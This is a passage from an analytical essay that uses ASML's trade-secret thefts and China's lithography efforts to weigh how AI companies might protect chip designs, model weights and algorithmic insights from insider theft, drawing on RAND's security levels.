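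Tacit knowledge cannot be copied from files, but people take it with them when they change jobs, and China has been paying them to do so. Still, a few dozen recruits cannot bring the practised cooperation of thousands of people at ASML's suppliers. XTAL had an easier task because its product was software, which needs no factory, and because the engineers who read the stolen code came from the team that had worked on it.

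### An alleged EUV machine and the Chinese alternatives

A complete machine would give a rival more to learn from than salvaged parts. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any component specially designed for one (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). It also argued that nobody could move a machine of about 180 tonnes unnoticed, or run one without the constant servicing it needs.

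The first part of the denial covers only what ASML itself shipped, so it doesn't rule out a resale by another owner. The point about servicing answers that possibility better. The US government has published no evidence. Anonymous officials said they had indications that ASML was acting in bad faith, but declined to show any, citing their sensitivity. The allegation should carry little weight until someone produces evidence. The evidence is stronger for parts, because Reuters' sources had already described graduates taking EUV components apart.

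China has meanwhile made more progress with the older DUV technology. Citing a single source, The Straits Times reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026) that the country has begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by placing a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, and that deliveries to large Chinese chipmakers are planned for 2026. Li (2026), in *China's DUV shock*, reports that the company in charge is Shanghai Aishengna, founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year against ASML's 130. None of these accounts traces the machines to stolen files.

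The gap with ASML is wider in EUV. In the autumn of 2026, a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a light source that it described as 90% Chinese-made. It delivers 15 watts, while ASML needed about 250 watts before its machines were fast enough for chipmakers to use in volume. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026) estimates that the light source is three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) reached a similar judgement on the gap in October. 钛媒体 credits the start-up's speed to Chinese suppliers of mirrors, vacuum pumps and power supplies, which had developed over many years. If that is right, a country can build the supplier network that Gilli and colleagues consider so hard to copy, but it takes a long time.

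*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese lithography machines might reach large-scale commercial use. It gives the mid 2030s for immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips and the late 2030s for EUV machines, as starting points to adjust in light of other evidence. China's first DUV deliveries do not refute these estimates, because a handful of machines is not large-scale use.

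ASML's history allows a rough estimate of when China could begin commercial production with its own EUV machines. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, and commercial production with its machines began 13 years later, in 2019. If the Shenzhen prototype of early 2025 is comparable to those tools, the same pace would lead to commercial production in 2038. If it is closer to ASML's first prototype of 2001, the date would be 2043. If former employees, salvaged parts and the knowledge that EUV works at all cut the remaining time in half, production would begin between about 2031 and 2034. That would save China roughly seven to nine years but still leave ASML alone in the market for several years. Low and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on such numbers, since ASML is the only company that has ever brought EUV machines into commercial use.

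### Dongfang's accounts

If stolen knowledge gave its recipients a lasting advantage, it might show in the accounts of Dongfang Jingyuan, the Beijing company whose engineers had access to ASML's code. On 30 June 2026, the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Dongfang's application for a listing. The Chinese financial daily 证券时报 reported the following figures from the prospectus in *东方晶源科创板IPO获受理 拟募资25亿元*.

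| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 375 | 317 | 883 |
| Research spending | 255 | 326 | 300 | 881 |
| Net loss | 239 | 138 | 478 | 855 |

Over three years Dongfang spent almost exactly as much on research as it earned in revenue, and its losses came to nearly the same amount. Zhitong Finance's *Dongfang Jingyuan Science and Technology Innovation Board's IPO has been inquired* (2026) gives the 2024 loss as 150 million yuan, which would raise the total loss to 867 million. Dongfang does not expect a profit before 2029, according to 中金在线's *IPO披露前瞻｜东方晶源完成首轮问询回复 盈利预测与产品置换获监管关注* (2026), an AI-generated analysis of the company's answers to the stock exchange.

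A decade after the copying, Dongfang still spends like a start-up, which could be a reason to doubt that the theft was worth much. ASML's lawyers might reply that Dongfang competes in a field that very few companies have ever entered. Its accounts aren't enough to show how much the theft helped, mainly because much of its business has little to do with the stolen software. Dongfang also makes machines that use electron beams to measure chips and find defects. 集微网, a Chinese semiconductor news site, reported that it had shipped 60 of them. 中金在线 reports that at the end of August 2026, hardware made up 551 million yuan of Dongfang's 820 million in outstanding orders. Software and services made up the other 269 million, about a third, and OPC can account for only part of that.

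Dongfang's losses may also come largely from its electron-beam machines. It agreed to replace 13 older machines with newer models, and by the end of 2025 it had written down its inventory by about 32%, compared with an average of 4.4% at similar companies. Problems with the machines don't show whether ASML's code was useful.

US export restrictions also make Dongfang's sales harder to interpret. Washington put the company on its Entity List in December 2024, which limits the American goods and technology it can buy. Revenue fell by 15% the next year, and the restrictions may have contributed. But US controls also give Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers, so their net effect on Dongfang's sales could be positive or negative.

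Profit may be the wrong measure, because a government that fears losing access to foreign OPC software could value a domestic supplier even if it loses money. To find out what the stolen code contributed, an engineer would have to run Dongfang's software on the same patterns as a product that another Chinese company started at about the same time without ASML's secrets. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

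### What East German spying yielded

Single companies make poor evidence partly because nobody knows how they would have done without the theft. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) tried to answer that question for a whole country, East Germany, by studying the information that its informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. They compared the amount of information each industrial sector received with changes in the sector's productivity gap between East and West Germany. They measured total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

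East German sectors that received more information caught up more with West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A summary of their 2017 working paper by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, reports a 41% gain in productivity for electronics and a return of more than 500 to 1 on a programme that cost €11 million (ITIF 2020). These older figures need caution because the published article revised the working paper's overall estimate. The return is also calculated against the cost of the spying alone.

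Two decades of systematic spying helped East Germany considerably but still left it far behind West Germany. By ITIF's account, West German productivity was about 3.6 times East Germany's, an East-to-West ratio of 0.28. Lowering that ratio by 13.3% gives 0.24, so without espionage the West would have been about 4.2 times as productive. This calculation mixes figures from two versions of the study and is only approximate.

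Glitz and Meyersson also found that the gains were especially large in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German frontier. This fits the ASML evidence fairly well. XTAL's engineers had code from their own former team, so they could use it at once. Chinese EUV developers were much further behind and needed experienced people and working optics before documents could help them much. The parallel is limited because the economists measured whole sectors of a planned economy, and a start-up with one product may behave quite differently.

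Most of East Germany's gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, so the number of thefts or gigabytes is a poor guide to the damage. Li's 2 million lines of code may have been worth less to XTAL than the manuals that Yu emailed to the staff.

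## What the cases show about protecting AI chips, weights and algorithms

Writers who want AI companies to tighten their security seldom seem to cite the ASML thefts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that American labs were practically giving their secrets to China. His example of an insider was an engineer arrested for stealing from Google. The first example in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* is the theft of plans for the F-35 fighter. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites American accusations against Huawei.

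The most detailed study of how AI know-how could leak comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 methods of attack, many with real examples. Neither its catalogue of methods nor its reference list mentions ASML. In Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*, a reporter comes closer by predicting more AI cases like those that semiconductor developers went through, though without naming any company.

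The comparison with ASML is still worth making because the oldest ASML case has more than ten years of aftermath to study, far more than any AI case.

### ASML as a warning

None of ASML's thieves had to break in from outside. Insiders worry AI companies too because they already have valid credentials and know the systems, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American intelligence research programme. ASML lost its software despite security that a jury found reasonable, and the same could happen to an AI company.

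ASML won almost everything a court could give it, but it could not collect the money, and the injunction did not reach the engineers in Beijing who had been able to open the stolen files. A court might help an AI company even less. XTAL had to sell its product to profit from it, so ASML could warn customers and block sales. Someone who steals model weights can run the model privately without selling anything.

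Leaked models also spread. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an ecosystem of derivative models grew up after Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model. The thief would also not face the commercial and legal pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

ASML also had trouble learning from its losses. In 2023 Wennink played down the data taken by the employee in China as "one piece of a puzzle you don't have the box for". Tom's Hardware's *Former ASML Employee Took Stolen Company Secrets to Huawei, Says Report* reports that the company considered its internal security much tighter by then. Yet Aksenov, the engineer convicted in Rotterdam, kept sharing chip-manufacturing files until August 2024. He may have copied ASML's files before the improvements,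 and tighter security cannot recover files that have already been taken. Wennink's comparison is fair for a lithography machine, but someone who steals a model's weights is much closer to having the whole model.

### Reasons to look elsewhere

Three thefts from one hardware company are a small sample, and a skewed one because it includes only thefts that somebody discovered. Theft by employees is also a poor model for much of what AI companies fear, including surveillance and sabotage of data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres depend on Chinese components that could be used for surveillance. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes one attack from the same study that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months.

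AI research also spreads legally. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observes that leading developers had become reluctant to publish, so efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. Trade-secret law does not cover a worker's general knowledge and skill. A commenter on *Information security considerations for AI and the long term*, a post by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim, accepted that stopping state hackers is extremely hard but doubted that it matters much, arguing that little research reaches other researchers through espionage. The commenter offered no data, and successful espionage would be hard to count.

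According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Marc Andreessen, an investor whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night, but nobody has published evidence of theft on that scale. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

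### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The sceptic's best evidence is a theft from an AI company. In 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Axios reports that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said that within weeks of the first thefts he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese AI start-up.

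By early 2023 Ding was setting up his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. After the jury's verdict, sentencing fell to the judge, who can impose up to 10 years in prison for each count of trade-secret theft and 15 for each count of economic espionage.

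Ding's case closely resembles XTAL. In both, engineers copied files while still employed and stored them online, and a founder had a company in China. Ding's case is the closer precedent for espionage against AI because the secrets concerned AI. They included custom hardware designs and software for advanced AI training, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Accounts of the verdict don't mention model weights.

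American prosecutors also acted faster against Ding than against XTAL. They indicted him in March 2024, about three months after he downloaded the files to his computer, whereas the criminal charges over XTAL came almost four years after the copying. Because of that speed, Ding's company had little time to build anything with the secrets, so his case is less useful for judging what they are worth. XTAL and Dongfang had years to use the stolen code, which makes the ASML cases better evidence of what happens after a theft.

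### Chip designs

The ASML cases are a better precedent for the theft of AI chip designs than for the theft of weights or algorithms. A rival with Google's chip designs would still need a factory that could make the chips, and the most advanced factories use EUV machines, which ASML is not allowed to sell in China. The rival's engineers could learn from the designs which choices had worked, but they would still need suppliers, practice and equipment, much as the team behind the EUV prototype in Shenzhen does.

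This is also an argument for export controls on equipment, since a government can stop a machine at the border more easily than an idea. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* questions whether such controls preserve a lead for long, citing a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that controls had held back innovation at the firms affected. That finding does not show that the controls failed, because a firm can innovate a great deal and remain far behind, as Chinese developers of EUV light sources have.

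### Model weights

Weights are much less like a lithography machine. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists only two things a thief would need in order to use stolen weights: the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, and the computing power to run it. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND put the price at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that rate a million words would cost less than $7, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. These prices are from 2024 and newer models differ, but the gap is so large that the conclusion probably holds. A small group would need little hardware to use a stolen model for a few dangerous tasks, but a government would need large data centres of advanced chips to run thousands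 of copies. Export controls on chips would therefore limit what a government gained from the theft.

Weights are easier to defend than source code in one respect, because they are much larger. At roughly 40 characters a line, the 2 million lines of source code taken from ASML come to about 80 megabytes. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much. If a company kept a two-terabyte model behind a connection limited to 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model out would take 200 days, while copying ASML's code would take about 12 minutes. RAND recommends hardware-enforced limits of this kind for companies that expect attacks by states.

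### Algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to train and run models better, are the closest match to the software stolen in the XTAL case. That software probably spared XTAL some dead ends. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted also stressed the value of knowing what does not work, and thought that someone could pass on an important idea in a 30-minute call. Such an idea can improve every model the recipient trains afterward, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which newer ones will overtake.

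Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also give a figure that allows a rough estimate of what insights are worth. Among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Someone who is m months behind and suddenly obtains every missing insight therefore gains as much as if their computing power had grown by a factor of

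2^(m/8).

This is 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, for a year's insights, about 1.7 for six months' and 8 for two years'.

Aschenbrenner used a similar rate, about 3.2 times a year, and compared it with American export controls, which he thought might triple the cost of computing power for Chinese labs. On these numbers, stealing one year's insights would roughly cancel the controls. He also wrote that algorithmic secrets could become worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. With a halving time of eight months, they would be worth that much only if the victim had a lead of 27 to 53 months and the thief obtained all the insights behind it.

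The figure of 2.8 is probably an upper estimate for most thefts, because it measures the progress of the whole field during years when, as Aschenbrenner himself noted, companies published most of their methods. A thief at one company would get only part of a year's progress, and the recipient would have discovered some of it anyway. However, the data end in 2023, and the pace may have changed since. If insights now accumulate twice as fast, a year's worth would be equivalent to 2^(12/4), or 8, times the computing power.

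How much a recipient gains from stolen secrets also depends on its own ability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite being trained with about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A company that capable has fewer secrets left to steal but can immediately use those it gets. East German spying brought the largest gains where the gap with the West was small, so the ability to use secrets may well matter more than having fewer left to steal.

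### Measures that address ASML's failures

RAND's two reports arrange protective measures in five levels, each designed for a stronger attacker than the last. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and Level 4 is meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading intelligence services. RAND compares such an operation to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. The table pairs events at ASML with measures that might have prevented them or limited the damage. These pairings are inferences, since RAND did not study the thefts.

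| What happened at ASML | Measure | Level at which it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers said on leaving that their new work was unrelated | Structured exit procedures | 2 |
| Aksenov had files that his job did not require | Access according to role and need | 2 |
| Li downloaded an entire program | Formal compartments, so that few people can reach everything | 3 |
| Lan took files away on a hard drive | A ban on removable storage, and software that detects or blocks copying | 3 |
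| Investigators examined Lan's computer only after he resigned | Monitoring for unusual behaviour by current staff | 3 |
| Yu emailed confidential manuals to XTAL's staff | Watermarking and tracking of documents | 3 |

The second row shows perhaps the clearest failure. Tom's Hardware reports that many of Aksenov's files were outside the work his employers had hired him to do. Narrower access would have left him with less to share, regardless of his motive or who was asking.

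Most of these measures are ordinary corporate security that other industries manage to carry out. Aschenbrenner gives the example of trading firms that keep their secrets even though an employee could reveal their advantage in an hour's conversation. He estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the main details of any one breakthrough.

It is unclear whether governments were behind the thefts, and the answer affects how much protection a company needs. If XTAL's engineers acted for themselves, level 3 is roughly the right level. If a state directed them, a company in ASML's position would need level 4 or 5, with measures such as isolated networks, shielded buildings and vetting to government standards. Some of these measures take years to prepare, so a company cannot wait until it knows who is after its secrets.

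No level prevents engineers from remembering what they learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a separate risk and note that they may not realise their knowledge is secret. The levels also rest largely on the judgment of 20 experts, only one of whom specialised in AI research. Nobody has tested whether a company at level 3 would have stopped Li.

### Slower research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to cost little. Restrictions become noticeable at level 3, and level 5 includes bans on remote work, travel limits and even on-site housing. Compartmentalizing knowledge is particularly awkward in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts largely agreed that strict measures would protect secrets but be expensive, and disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

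Aschenbrenner thinks American labs would do better to keep a lead while working at 90% of full speed than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. This comparison is too stark, because labs would lose some secrets but not all of them under either policy. A 10% slowdown sets a lab back about 1.2 months a year. The security measures that cause it lengthen the lab's lead only if they delay its rivals by more than that.

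Basic measures could easily pass that test, since one theft like Li's might save a competitor more than a year. The strictest measures might fail it if most insights reached rivals through publications and job changes anyway. A lab that slows down alone may also lose ground to less careful competitors, and another reader of Ladish and Heim's post feared that this would favour whoever builds dangerous AI fastest. Aschenbrenner calls this problem a tragedy of the commons, which is a reason for rules that bind every leading lab.

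### Suspicion of staff

Tighter security also burdens employees. *AI Security Priorities* argues that ordinary background checks are not enough, citing Ding's conviction and schemes in which remote workers get IT jobs under stolen identities. It favours stronger vetting and something like security clearances for staff with access to sensitive AI systems. Such checks usually look at foreign ties, and companies could easily come to suspect everyone from China or Russia.

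The ASML cases give little support for screening people by nationality. According to ASML, the XTAL thieves had various nationalities and stole for money, and a check on foreign ties could miss that motive. Even where nationality helps predict theft, thieves are rare. If one in a thousand employees from some country would ever steal, excluding them all would turn away 999 honest people for each thief.

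Singling out Chinese-born researchers could also help China recruit them, since people who feel unwelcome at a Western company would presumably be easier to hire. The Shenzhen project already relies on Chinese-born ASML veterans. Limits on access and checks on unusual copying avoid most of this harm because they apply to everyone. They also address what the thieves at ASML did.
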